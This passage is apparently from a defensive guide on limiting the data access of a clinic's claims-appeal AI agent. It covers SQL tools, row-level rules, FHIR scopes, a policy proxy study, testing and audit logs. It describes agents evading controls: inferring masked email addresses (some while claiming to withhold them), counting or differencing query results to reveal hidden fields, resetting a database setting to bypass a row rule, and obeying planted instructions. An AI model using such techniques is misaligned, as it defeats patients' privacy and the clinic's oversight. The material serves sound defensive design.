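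Markers also limit what the agent can pass to other tools, where oversharing is common. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found unnecessary private data in 81 to 88 percent of the tool calls that three older models made, and in 36 to 76 percent even when the models were prompted to protect privacy. The paper's software rewrites each call before it is sent, for example by removing a detail or making it less exact. With markers in claim 0582, the agent couldn't include the patient's name in a call to an outside medical dictionary, because the model would never have received it.

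## Limiting records and fields in operational systems

A claims database stores information in tables, with a row for each claim and a column for each kind of fact, so limiting an agent means choosing which rows and columns a request can return. Scheduling systems and patient records work in much the same way. For claim 0417, the appeals agent needs only the claim's current status from these systems, and perhaps the dates of the patient's physical therapy.

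### General and narrow tools

The quickest way to connect an agent to a database is to give it a tool that runs any query the model writes in SQL, the standard database language. The agent can use this tool to answer almost any question, so the developer rarely has to change it.

Suppose the clinic's claims table has 200,000 rows and 30 columns, including names, diagnoses, Social Security numbers and staff notes. While drafting the appeal, the agent might look up how the same insurer treated similar claims:

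```
run_sql("SELECT * FROM claims
         WHERE insurer = 'Northfield' AND procedure = 'lumbar MRI'")
```

The asterisk in this query requests every column, so the agent receives the diagnosis and Social Security number of every patient whose back scan the clinic has billed to that insurer. This happens even though the query isn't malicious and its results might improve the letter.

A narrow tool answers one question:

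```
get_claim_status()

{"claim": "0417", "status": "denied",
 "denial_code": "PT-01", "appeal_deadline": "2026-12-18"}
```

The call has no arguments because the server takes the claim number from the access token. A tool that accepts a claim number from the model is just as safe if the server checks that number against the token.

| | "Run this SQL" | "Get claim status" |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | Any query | Nothing |
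| Rows within reach | 200,000, plus any other table the account can read | 1 |
| Columns within reach | 30 | 4 |
| Values within reach | 6 million or more | 4 |

A read-only account would stop the general tool from changing or deleting claims, but it would not reduce any number in the table.

A developer can turn a narrow tool into a general one by pasting the model's text straight into a query. If the tool accepts a claim number and the model supplies `0417' OR '1'='1`, the database treats the second half as a condition that is always true and returns every claim. The standard remedy is a parameterized query, which handles whatever the model supplies as a value and never as part of the command.

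A developer has to write a separate narrow tool for each question. This takes little work for appeals, which involve the same few questions every time. It takes more for an agent that helps the billing manager find out why denials rose in the autumn, since nobody can list her questions in advance.

The developer also has to consider what each column contains. A scheduling tool for claim 0417 could return the dates of this patient's physical therapy visits and whether she attended. If it also returned the free-text "reason for visit" column, the agent could see anything staff had typed there. A tool that listed all of a day's appointments would be worse, because it would name every patient scheduled that day.

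### Views and row-level rules

The database can enforce limits of its own, which still hold if the tool server has a flaw. A view is a saved query that other programs can read as if it were a table:

```
CREATE VIEW open_denials AS
  SELECT claim_id, status, denial_code, appeal_deadline
  FROM claims WHERE status = 'denied';
```

The administrator lets the server's account read this view but not the claims table. Even a general query tool could then read only 1,200 rows of four columns each, which is 4,800 values instead of 6 million. A view without names, claim numbers or notes might be a reasonable compromise for the billing manager's agent.

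A row-level rule is a condition that the database adds to every query from a given account. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a rule for the appeals agent could look like this:

```
CREATE POLICY one_claim ON claims
  FOR SELECT TO appeals_agent
  USING (claim_id = current_setting('app.claim_id'));
```

Before each query, the tool server copies the claim number from the token into the setting `app.claim_id`. A request for the entire claims table then returns only that claim's row.

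A model that can write its own SQL could bypass this rule, because PostgreSQL lets any account change a setting of this kind. A query could switch the claim number to 0582 and then read that claim. The rule works well behind a narrow tool, where the model has no way to send such a command, and it limits the damage if the tool's own check has a bug.

Administrators can also leave gaps by accident. PostgreSQL ignores row-level rules until someone enables them for the table, and by default they don't apply to the table's owner. A view normally reads the table with the permissions of the view's owner, so a rule for the agent's account may not limit what the agent reads through the view. The clinic can check by logging in with the agent's account and trying to read a claim the rules should block.

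Many clinics can't add views or rules because a vendor runs the database and offers access only through its own interface. For patient records, that interface usually follows a common standard.

### SMART on FHIR scopes

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is HL7's standard for exchanging health records. It divides a patient's record into typed entries called resources. A lab result or blood pressure reading is an Observation, for example, and a diagnosis is a Condition. SMART on FHIR adds OAuth scopes, which specify the resources an app may use and what it may do with them.

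HL7's *SMART App Launch* gives this scope as an example:

```
patient/Observation.rs?category=http://terminology.hl7.org/
  CodeSystem/observation-category|laboratory
```

(The line break is only for display.) "Patient" limits the app to one patient, and "Observation" is the resource type. The letters "rs" stand for read and search. The other three possible operations are create, update and delete. The part after the question mark limits the app to laboratory results, so it can't read other observations, such as vital signs.

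The first word matters most for an agent, because it determines how many patients the app can reach:

| Scope | Whose observations the app can read |
|---|---|
| patient/Observation.rs | One patient's |
| user/Observation.rs | Those of every patient the signed-in user can see |
| system/Observation.rs | Those of every patient the clinic's policy for the app allows, with no user present |

With a patient scope, the record system limits the app to one patient's chart, but the scope itself doesn't identify the patient, and the model doesn't choose one. If the clerk starts the agent from an open chart, the system sends that patient's identifier along with the token. If she starts it elsewhere, the app can ask the system to have her choose a patient. At the hypothetical clinic, switching the scope from "patient" to "user" could expand the agent's access from one chart to almost 40,000 if a doctor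 is signed in.

An asterisk in place of the resource type gives access to all types, including any that the record system adds later. An app with "patient/*.rs" that reads only diagnoses and lab results today could read genetic data next year without anyone approving it. The system may also grant more than the app requested. HL7 gives the example of an app that requests access to allergies and receives access to everything, and advises developers to check what they were granted. A tool server should not start if its token grants more access than expected.

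Scopes select whole resources, so they can't remove a sensitive comment from a lab result. A category scope also returns every matching resource, even one that belongs to other categories, according to HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States.

The user's own permissions still apply, and this can mislead an agent. HL7 warns that a search may report success even when some results have been left out. If the appeals agent searches for therapy records and gets an empty list, it can't tell whether the patient had no therapy or the system withheld the entries. It might then concede the insurer's point. To warn the agent without revealing whether anything is missing, the tool server could attach the same sentence to every result: "This list may be incomplete; ask the clerk before stating that something did not happen."

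#### What US certification requires

Most record systems in the United States should now support scopes by category. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the federal certification program for health record software. According to MITRE's *ONC Certification Program*, certification is voluntary, but the vast majority of record systems have it because the government pays health systems an incentive to use certified products.

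According to eCFR's *§ 170.215 Application Programming Interface Standards*, federal rules stopped accepting version 1.0.0 of SMART App Launch on January 1, 2026, and now call for version 2.0.0, which introduced category-based access limits. ONC gave developers two extra months, saying in its *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025) that it would not enforce the deadline before March 1, after a government shutdown had made its testing tools unavailable.

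HealtheData1's *USCDI4 Sandbox*, a test copy of the US Core guide, requires category scopes for only two resource types, Condition and Observation. This helps little with claim 0417, because FHIR treats a therapist's notes as documents. A certified system might offer the agent either all of the patient's documents or none. In that case, the tool server has to request the documents itself and pass on only the therapy notes. HL7 also classes some finer limits, such as scopes that refer to a list of diagnosis codes, as experimental, even where a system supports them.

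ONC has since cut the program back. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the new rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The GAO says the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, with some parts following on January 1.

The scope requirement will probably survive. The criterion for FHIR interfaces isn't among the criteria that the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), discusses changing. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* described it as part of the program's "stable core" under the earlier proposal. ONC explains in the final rule that it is removing older requirements to concentrate on FHIR, and mentions the Model Context Protocol as a standard that developers could combine with FHIR. But the rule also has a chapter on technical standards,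 so a clinic that depends on category scopes should check section 170.215 again after December 28.

A clinic may lack this feature even if certified products offer it. ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* notes that federal information-blocking rules don't require providers to install the certified interface. The clinic should ask its vendor which category scopes its installation supports, then test them.

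### A vendor's design with limits on tools, fields and records

SMART scopes apply only to systems that use FHIR. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published a broader design for healthcare agents in 2026. In its example, which is similar to claim 0417 but from the insurer's side, a caseworker asks an agent whether a patient's lower-back MRI meets the requirements for prior authorization.

Without limits, an agent that calls an eligibility tool receives the member's full record, including Social Security number, address and claims history. AWS points out that ordinary role-based access doesn't prevent this. A caseworker's role lets her see eligibility data, but she has no way to tell the system to give the agent only the coverage status.

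The design adds limits at three levels. A policy at the gateway, which all tool calls pass through, lets the prior authorization agent call the eligibility tool but not the billing tool. The eligibility tool returns only two fields, the coverage status and the insurer's network. Before disclosing any member's record, it checks the caseworker's token, so the agent can't use access that she lacks. If the agent proposes to deny the request, the system waits for her to confirm.

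For the appeals agent, the field limit is the most useful part to copy, and the clinic can do so without buying anything from AWS. The record limit is looser than the appeal requires because it depends on what the caseworker may see, so it might not stop the agent from looking up another member she handles. AWS reports no test of its design, and many of the controls rely on products that AWS sells.

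### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), and reports a large test of it. A proxy applies rules to both the agent's request and the data system's reply. The rules are "out of band" because they operate on a channel the agent can't read or change.

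Two people or teams write the rules. The data owner, such as the clinic's billing manager, writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do with the claims system. Whoever builds an agent can write a second policy for that agent, which can only remove access. The proxy's credential for the claims system sets a third limit. If *O*, *A* and *C* are the sets of requests and results that the owner's policy, the agent's policy and the credential allow, the agent can get only what is in all three:

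*O* ∩ *A* ∩ *C*

If a clinic does not write a policy for an agent, even by oversight, the agent gets all the access that the owner's policy and the credential allow.

#### A request for denied claims

Suppose the appeals agent requests 500 denied MRI claims from the claims system. A part of the proxy called the connector translates the request into the terms used in the policies, which are the requester, the operation and the type of record. The proxy gets the agent's identity from the platform that runs the agent, because the model could write a false identity in the request. The table shows how two invented policies would combine.

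| Stage | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Billing agents may list claims | No further limit | The request may proceed |
| Narrowed query | Open denials, at most 100 | Claim 0417, at most 5 | Open denials that are also claim 0417, at most 5 |
| Row filter | Open denials | Claim 0417 | The proxy drops any other claim in the reply |
| Field removal | Keep claim number, status, deadline and notes | Keep the same fields and the diagnosis | The proxy removes the diagnosis |
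| Masking | Hide phone numbers in notes | No further limit | The notes arrive without recognizable phone numbers |

The gate refuses every request by default, and only the owner's policy can change that. Either policy can then refuse the request or hold it until a person decides. Requests that are refused or on hold do not reach the claims system.

If the request is allowed, the proxy rewrites it before forwarding it, joining the conditions with "and" and using the lower of the two maximums. This keeps the other 1,199 denials inside the claims system. The row filter then repeats the check on the reply, because some systems ignore or misapply a condition.

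The proxy filters rows before it removes fields because a row rule may depend on a field that the agent isn't allowed to see. For example, the proxy could exclude claims from the addiction program, then remove the column that names the program. Masking, unlike removal, keeps the field and hides either its whole value or certain patterns within it. Pattern masking is the least reliable step because it has the same weaknesses as any masking of free text.

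The proxy handles requests to change data in a similar way. If the agent were allowed to update a claim's notes but not its amount, the proxy could remove the change to the amount from a request to update both.

Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order of the rules doesn't matter and an agent's policy can never allow more access than the owner's. Both properties are useful in a hospital, where a dozen people might add rules over several years. The proof depends on every request passing through the proxy and the connector describing every field correctly, and it doesn't establish that the owner chose the right maximum level of access.

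Describing the fields takes real work with ready-made tool servers. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, where only 234 of the tools (13 percent) declared their output format. Someone would have to write and maintain descriptions for the rest, because a proxy can't remove a field it can't recognize.

### What the OBPE test found

The test used 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira, which teams use to track software problems, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT and other departments. The four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Millstone and colleagues ran each task three times under 17 combinations of model and protection, for 3,621 trials in total.

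The main comparison covers 852 planned trials with a prompt containing six data-handling rules and 852 with the same prompt plus OBPE. A trial counted as a "trace failure" if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
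| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Task completed safely and usefully | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt removed almost all protected values from the agents' answers but did not much reduce what the agents read. Protected data still entered the context in more than half of the trials.

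In 20 of the tasks, another model acted as an attacker and could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. This attacker caused a trace failure in 74.9 percent of completed runs with the prompt alone and 0.9 percent with OBPE.

#### Why fulfillment fell and useful work rose

The "task fulfilled" measure counts a task as done even if the policy forbade it, so an agent that made a forbidden update on request would score well. Under the test's policies, OBPE was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two more for approval, so the agents couldn't fulfill any of those twelve. Those tasks alone could account for up to 17 points of the 18-point fall.

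The rest of the fall reflects work that the policy allowed but the agents did not finish, perhaps because the proxy had removed something they needed. Agents with OBPE fulfilled 90.0 percent of the five tasks that the proxy left unchanged, and 71.7 percent of the 54 in which it narrowed the request or the reply.

The last row of the table gives the share of trials that were safe and useful, meaning the agent did allowed work without a trace failure and without paraphrasing a protected fact. Prompted agents failed this test on most of the jobs they fulfilled, so the safe and useful share could rise while fulfillment fell.

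The table shows a rise of 36.9 points in safe and useful completion, but the paper's main estimate is 21.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 9.5 to 35.2. The two figures use different weights. Many of the 71 tasks are variants of one another, and they form 35 groups, the largest with 12 tasks and most with only one. The table counts every trial equally, so the largest group has 12 times the influence of a group with one task. The main estimate compares the same tasks with and without OBPE and gives each group equal weight. By the same method, the fall in trace failures is 41.2 points instead of 57.4. The lower figures are the better guide because variants of the same scenario are not independent evidence.

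A language model judged whether each task was fulfilled. When a second model was used as a check, the gain in safe and useful work was 19.1 points. No person reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed.

#### Rows, fields and masks

Millstone and colleagues also added the protections one layer at a time, using only Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt. With the gate, narrowed queries and row filtering alone, 46.7 percent of trials were free of trace failures. Adding field removal raised the share to 69.4 percent. Masking whole fields and blocking forbidden changes then raised it to 88.6 percent, and masking patterns in text raised it to 100 percent.

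The low starting figure suggests that limiting the agent to the right row is not enough for the clinic. Restricting it to claim 0417 protects the other patients but leaves the Social Security number in that claim's record exposed. The final 100 percent depends on patterns that the researchers planted in the text, so it is weak evidence of how well masking would work on a doctor's notes.

Having a second model check the agent's answers worked much less well than OBPE. With this kind of reviewer, 58.6 percent of Sonnet's trials still had a trace failure, because the check came too late.

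#### How far the results apply to a clinic

Everyone who wrote the paper works for Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version of OBPE in production and has a commercial interest in the result. They published the code, tasks and transcripts, so others can check the analysis. They also disclosed a defect in the simulated systems, which failed to process the combined query correctly in 116 trials of the main comparison and applied too broad a filter in 65 of those. Leaving out all 116 lowered the estimated reduction in trace failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. A clinic should still have its proxy refuse any query that it can't combine reliably.

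The test used synthetic records and no clinical data. The simulated systems left out formatted text and deeply nested records, both common in health records. The researchers also chose mostly tasks that required the policy to intervene. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

The test also measured how well the proxy enforced policies that its own developers had written for these tasks. A billing manager writing her first policy will make mistakes that the test couldn't detect. Good evidence shows that a proxy can enforce limits on rows and fields that a prompt can't, but a clinic can't use 0.2 percent as a forecast of its own failure rate.

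### What an agent can infer from permitted results

An agent can still work out a value that has been removed. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the final answer contained an exact email address that had never entered the context. The agents had seen a person's name and the pattern of the organization's addresses, and they combined the two. Some did so while explaining why they would not reveal the address.

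Medical facts can be as easy to infer as an email address, and exposing them is more serious. If the clinic hides the diagnosis column but leaves the procedure column, a claim for methadone treatment still points to opioid addiction. The clinic should look for columns that reveal each other and hide them together, though it can't find every such link, particularly in notes.

Counts can also reveal hidden values. In one trial, OBPE masked the email field, but the agent could still use that field to filter its searches. It searched for addresses containing "@partner," then for those containing "yara" or "singh," and reported the number of matches. None of the replies contained an address. The measure of trace failures missed this, though one of the two judging models counted it as a disclosure.

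An agent can get around a tool's refusal to report small counts by comparing large ones. Suppose the clinic gives a reporting agent a tool that counts open denials but doesn't report any number below ten. The agent asks how many open denials involve patients with kidney disease, and the tool returns 88. When the agent repeats the query without claim 0582, the tool returns 87. Both counts are above ten, but the difference shows that the patient in claim 0582 has kidney disease. Database researchers described this kind of attack, known as a tracker, in the 1970s.

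Millstone and colleagues suggest several defenses, including rounded counts, minimum group sizes and a limit on how much an agent can learn over a series of queries, but they tested none of them. They also warn against simply banning filters on hidden fields, because the owner's row rules may need those fields. The proxy would have to distinguish the conditions a policy adds from those the agent supplies.

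Error messages can also reveal information. If a tool returns "access denied" for claim 0582 and "not found" for a claim number that doesn't exist, an agent can find out which claims are real. The server should return the same message in both cases.

The appeals agent can't run the counting attack, because its tools accept no filters and return no counts. The billing manager's reporting agent does need counts, so the clinic could have a program calculate a fixed set of monthly totals by insurer and denial reason, with small groups merged, and let the agent read only those totals. The manager would have to ask a person for anything else, but the agent couldn't single out a patient by varying its questions.

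## Choosing, testing and reviewing a scope

Before configuring these controls, a clinic has to decide what an appeal requires. A clerk who writes appeals is the best person to ask, because she knows which documents persuade insurers. She lists the steps, and a developer matches each one to the data and the operation it needs.

| Step | Data | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why the insurer refused | Denial letter | Read |
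| Check that the clinic can still appeal | Claim status, denial code, deadline | Look up this claim |
| Find proof of earlier treatment | Therapy dates, exam findings, order for the scan | Read the extracted form |
| Write the appeal | The draft | Save |
| Fill a gap | The missing fact | Ask the clerk |

The clinic grants the agent only these operations and runs it on perhaps 50 closed appeals, including some unusual ones. Test runs on real records also use PHI, so they need the same limits as live work.

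Someone then reviews the refused requests. Some will be for data the agent could do without, and others will show that it needs information the scope doesn't provide. If the agent keeps requesting medication lists because insurers want proof that a patient has taken anti-inflammatory drugs, the clinic can add one field for this to the form and still withhold the lists.

Permissions that no run used are candidates for removal, but a test of 50 cases can miss a rare need. If 5 percent of appeals require a permission, there is about an 8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁰) that none of the 50 will require it. The clinic can still remove the permission if the clerk can supply the same information when an appeal needs it.

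### Permissions the agent uses but doesn't need

An agent may use a tool often and still not need it. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, define a tool's necessity as the difference it makes to the chance of success:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

Luo and colleagues estimate this by removing tools and running the task again. In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It ran terminal commands in 31 percent of its attempts, so a rule based on frequency would have kept the terminal. But removing the terminal made no measurable difference, because the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead. Removing the tool for reading those copies cut the success rate from 93 to 5 percent.

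*SkillScope* (2026) describes a similar replay with one action removed or disabled. It also counts an action as excessive if the user's request didn't authorize it, even if the action helped.

The appeals agent might look up therapy dates in the scheduling system in half of its test runs. If the therapist's summary also gives the dates, and a clerk finds the letters just as good without the lookup, the clinic can drop the tool. The clinic should also check what the agent reads in place of the lookup. If the agent requests twenty more pages of the chart to replace a tool that returned six dates, removing the tool exposes more of the patient's record than keeping it.

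### The appeals agent's scope on one page

*Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) recommends that hospitals write down, for each agent, who is accountable for it, what it may access, and which actions need a person's approval. The whole scope for claim 0417 fits in a table.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Draft an appeal of one denied claim; the billing manager is accountable |
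| Identity | The agent's own account, linked to the clerk who opened the appeal |
| Token | Works only on the billing tool server and only for claim 0417, with denials:read, claims:status and drafts:write |
| Folders | Read Denials/claim-0417; read and write Drafts/claim-0417 |
| Mailbox | Denials mailbox only, covered by denials:read; one fixed search for this claim, at most 5 messages |
| Document extraction | A fixed form filled in by a separate reader; at most 8 pages before the clerk must approve more |
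| Claim fields | Claim number, status, denial code, appeal deadline |
| Missing facts | Ask the clerk |
| Forbidden operations | Send, forward, delete, create mail rules, search the drive, run SQL, open web pages, run code |
| Forbidden records | Other patients' files, entire charts, psychotherapy notes, Part 2 records |
| Expiry of access | After 15 minutes, or as soon as the clerk closes the appeal |
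| Expiry of this scope | After six months, unless the billing manager renews it |

The clinic should count the patients whose records the agent can reach before and after applying the scope. It should also count how many the agent could reach if the tool server's own checks failed and only the limits on the server's accounts remained.

| Source | Before | After | After, if the server's checks fail |
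|---|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | 40,000 | 1 | Up to 1,200 |
| Claims database | Up to 40,000 | 1 | Up to 1,200 |
| Email | Everyone mentioned in the billing office's mail | 1 | Everyone mentioned in the denials mailbox |

The last column assumes that the server's accounts can open only the "Denials" and "Drafts" folders, the database view of open denials, and the denials mailbox. If any account can open more, the number goes back up, and nobody will notice while the server's checks work.

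These counts are per appeal. At 300 appeals a month, the agent will still read files from about 3,600 appeals a year.

### Testing that the scope holds

A test program should send forbidden requests directly to the tool server. If the clinic tests only by asking the agent to misbehave, the model may refuse to send those requests, and the server's restrictions will not be tested.

| Request, with a token for claim 0417 | Correct result |
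|---|---|
| Read claim 0417's denial letter | The server returns it |
| Read claim 0582's denial letter | Refused |
| Read the same letter through a path containing ".." or a link | Refused |
| Look up the status of claim 0582 | Refused, with the same message as for a claim that doesn't exist |
| Call "send email," which isn't on the tool list | Refused |
| Read claim 0417's letter after the clerk closes the appeal | Refused |
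| Read claim 0417's letter with a token for the scheduling server | Refused |

The first row is there because a server that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. The clinic should also log in with the server's account and try to open a file outside "Denials" and "Drafts." Otherwise, the server's checks may hide that its account has too much access.

Decoy records can catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for. A decoy is an invented patient's file with a name or number that appears nowhere else. The clinic plants decoys among the real files and has a program search everything the tools return for those names and numbers. No appeal concerns an invented patient, so if a decoy's name or number appears in the agent's context, a limit has failed.

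Decoys are most likely to detect large leaks. Suppose the clinic adds 12 decoys to its 1,200 open denials. A fault that returns 50 claims at random has about a 40 percent chance of including a decoy, but only a 5 percent chance if it returns five. The clinic can improve the odds by giving decoys the same surnames, insurers and denial codes as real claims, because a faulty search is most likely to return similar records. It also has to keep decoys out of its bills and statistics, and make sure the agent can't access the list of decoys.

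The clinic should repeat all these tests after every change to a server or tool. Under the rules in *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026), Maryland's state agencies must have a read-only server reviewed again before using any new tool that isn't read-only. If an agency can't establish that a server's tools are read-only, it must treat the server as one that can make changes.

A vendor may update a hosted server without telling the clinic. The client can save a fingerprint of the tool list, including descriptions and arguments, and stop if the list changes. This won't detect new code behind an unchanged description, so the clinic should also run the tests on a schedule. It should rerun the past appeals when it changes models, because a new model may need different data to write an acceptable letter.

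### What the audit log must record

If the patient in claim 0417 asks who has seen her therapy notes, the clinic needs an entry like this for every call:

```
{"time": "2026-12-07T10:04:12", "person": "clerk-12",
 "agent": "appeals-agent", "claim": "0417", "patient": "2291",
 "purpose": "appeal of denied claim", "tool": "read_form",
 "returned": ["earlier_treatment", "exam_findings"],
 "source_pages": [3, 7], "result": "allowed",
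 "scope_version": 4}
```

Bhatt's minimum record includes the time, the tool or action, and the outcome. That may be enough to investigate a malfunction, but it doesn't identify the patient or the clerk.

The purpose of each request matters because someone with a valid login can use it improperly. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) concerns a physician who searched a shared hospital record system for newborn boys, then contacted their parents to offer circumcisions through his private practice. Such searches could look like ordinary care in a log that contains only names and times. The claims software should supply the purpose and claim number for the appeals agent's requests, since a model could supply a plausible reason for any request.

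The log is also sensitive because it links patients to claims and treatments, even without the text of any document. Few people should be able to read it, and the agent should not have access. The log should record page numbers and field names rather than the contents of those pages and fields.

The log also needs protection against changes, because an attacker who takes over the tool server will want to erase the evidence. Bhatt requires remote servers to keep logs in a central, tamper-resistant system. The tool server should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the clinic should regularly save the latest one somewhere else.

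Logs are useful only if someone reviews them. Imprivata's summary of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guidance recommends establishing each agent's normal pattern so that deviations stand out. A simple rule for the appeals agent is to raise an alert whenever calls under one claim number return data on more than one patient.

### Expiry and the Ontario note-taker

In September 2024, a note-taking bot joined an Ontario hospital's meeting using access that should have ended when a physician left in June 2023. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, identifies as security gaps both the outdated invitation and the physician's use of his personal email address for the meeting group, which was against hospital policy.

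Scassa reports in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the hospital deactivated his work email account, but the invitation remained in his personal calendar. He installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024 and gave it access to that calendar. The transcript included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment information.

The hospital learned of the breach from the bot's summary email. It asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. It also told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly.

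The hospital has since blocked such tools on its own network, but this probably wouldn't have stopped a bot running from a former employee's personal account. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address the cause more directly. One is an audit of how the hospital ends departing staff's access, including their access to calendar invitations. The other is a virtual lobby for meetings about patients, where the host has to admit each participant.

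Brinsa points out that no system checked whether the reason for the access still existed. An automatic end date would have forced that check. If the invitation had expired every six months, and the organizer had been required to confirm the list of names instead of renewing it with one click, the physician's access would have ended by December 2023.

The appeals agent's access should end after an event such as the clerk closing the appeal or leaving the clinic, and also on a fixed date in case nobody records the event. The clinic also has to look for access that closing the agent's account won't end, such as sharing links and calendar invitations.

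### Fixed roles and scopes computed for each task

Most organizations grant access by role, which is easy to manage but doesn't distinguish between patients. Mondaq's *IPC imposes second monetary penalty under Ontario's health privacy law* describes a patient service clerk at a children's hospital who inappropriately opened 436 patients' records. Her account evidently let her open them whether or not her work required it.

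*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared roles with scopes computed from a description of each task. The test used invented office tasks and 15 permissions, weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Limits by department removed 27.9 percent of the weighted permissions. Adding a small language model that predicted what each task required raised this to 84.4 percent.

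That measure counts any removal as an improvement, including removal of permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. With both limits in place, 23 percent of tasks lost at least one permission they required. For practical use, Noyan had required that this figure be no more than 10 percent and that precision reach a set minimum, and no version met both requirements. All the test tasks were legitimate, and Noyan warns that the model would grant too much if an attacker altered the task description.

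Luo and colleagues group similar tasks into about seven roles. On three public benchmarks, their method reduced the average number of tools available for a task from 45.7 to 9.9, while task success fell from 79.4 to 78.2 percent. In 6.8 percent of sessions, the role was unclear and the system asked the user to confirm additional access. In tests with planted instructions, agents took a high-risk action in 6.1 percent of cases, down from 58.2 percent. The tests used simulated environments and older models, such as GPT-4o.

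#### Risk-aware tool gating

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, recompute the list of visible tools at every step. Each tool has a description of what it needs and produces, plus a risk level. A program looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading has a risk of 0, reversible changes have a risk of 1, and irreversible or external actions, such as sending email, have a risk of 4. λ sets how strongly the program avoids risk. The agent can't see a risky tool, even one on the chosen route, until a trusted step has confirmed a specific fact, such as the recipient.

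Iyer and Babu tested this on 80 tasks designed to make a risky tool tempting, with three planted instructions for each. The test agent was a simple program that followed a planted instruction whenever the tool it required was visible to the agent.

| Tools the agent could see | Planted instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% |
| Those it could currently run | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 25% |
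| Those needed for the next step and authorized | 0% |

Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, produced the same 25 and 0 percent with the last two methods. As in Uppala's experiment with filtered tool lists, the zero follows from the design. The 25 percent reflects how many tasks Iyer and Babu wrote with a risky shortcut, so it doesn't predict the rate in practice.

The choice of λ affected whether the agent could finish. Suppose a task has a one-step shortcut that uses a high-risk tool and a safe route of four steps. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut scores 3 and the safe route 4, so the program picks the shortcut and gets stuck because the tool isn't authorized. At λ = 2 the shortcut scores 9, so the program takes the safe route. In the benchmark, the lower setting blocked half of the tasks that required authorization, and the higher one blocked none.

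When planted text could forge the authorization, the protection failed and the attacks' success rate returned to 25 percent. In the benchmark, reading an email can count as confirming its recipient, based on verified details of the message. A clinic should require more, because a fraudster's email can have valid details too.

The appeals agent's role fixes which operations it can use, and each claim number determines which records it can reach, so it doesn't need a model or a search program to compute its scope. Computed scopes would be more useful for a general office assistant that gets a different request every hour, but Noyan's results suggest that they still block too much legitimate work to enforce without a fallback.

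### What narrow scopes cost

A scope that blocks a fifth of legitimate work will not last long in a busy billing office. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations should count false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. If the appeals agent were wrongly blocked at Noyan's rate of 23 percent, 276 of the 1,200 open claim denials would need a clerk's help, which would take nearly 14 hours at three minutes each. Appeals are much more uniform than Noyan's tasks, so the real rate should be lower, and the trial on past appeals will give the clinic its own estimate.

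Asking a person to approve each exception reduces failures but may not provide much control. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. They propose leasing extra access for a short time, counting it against a budget, and showing the agent how much of the budget each option would use. The access ends automatically, even if the person who approved it forgets to revoke it. They have not tested this proposal.

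Staff may also give up on a restricted agent and paste the chart into a public chatbot, which would expose far more than a slightly wider scope would. The Imprivata survey found that unapproved tools are common in hospitals, but this doesn't show that strict limits cause staff to use them. The clinic can watch for this by counting the appeals that clerks start with the agent but finish without it.

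#### Urgent access

Emergencies are the strongest reason to allow exceptions. The Security Rule requires a procedure for obtaining electronic PHI in an emergency. Hospitals commonly provide "break-the-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a record outside her normal permissions by giving a reason, and someone reviews the access afterward.

The appeals agent should not have an emergency access procedure. If a deadline is hours away and the agent can't get a document, the clerk can find it and write the letter herself. For a clinical agent, the doctor rather than the agent should declare the emergency, because any message the agent reads could falsely claim that a patient is dying. The agent can then use her access to that one patient's records for perhaps an hour, with immediate notice to the privacy office. Frequent use of emergency access would suggest that the normal scope is too narrow.

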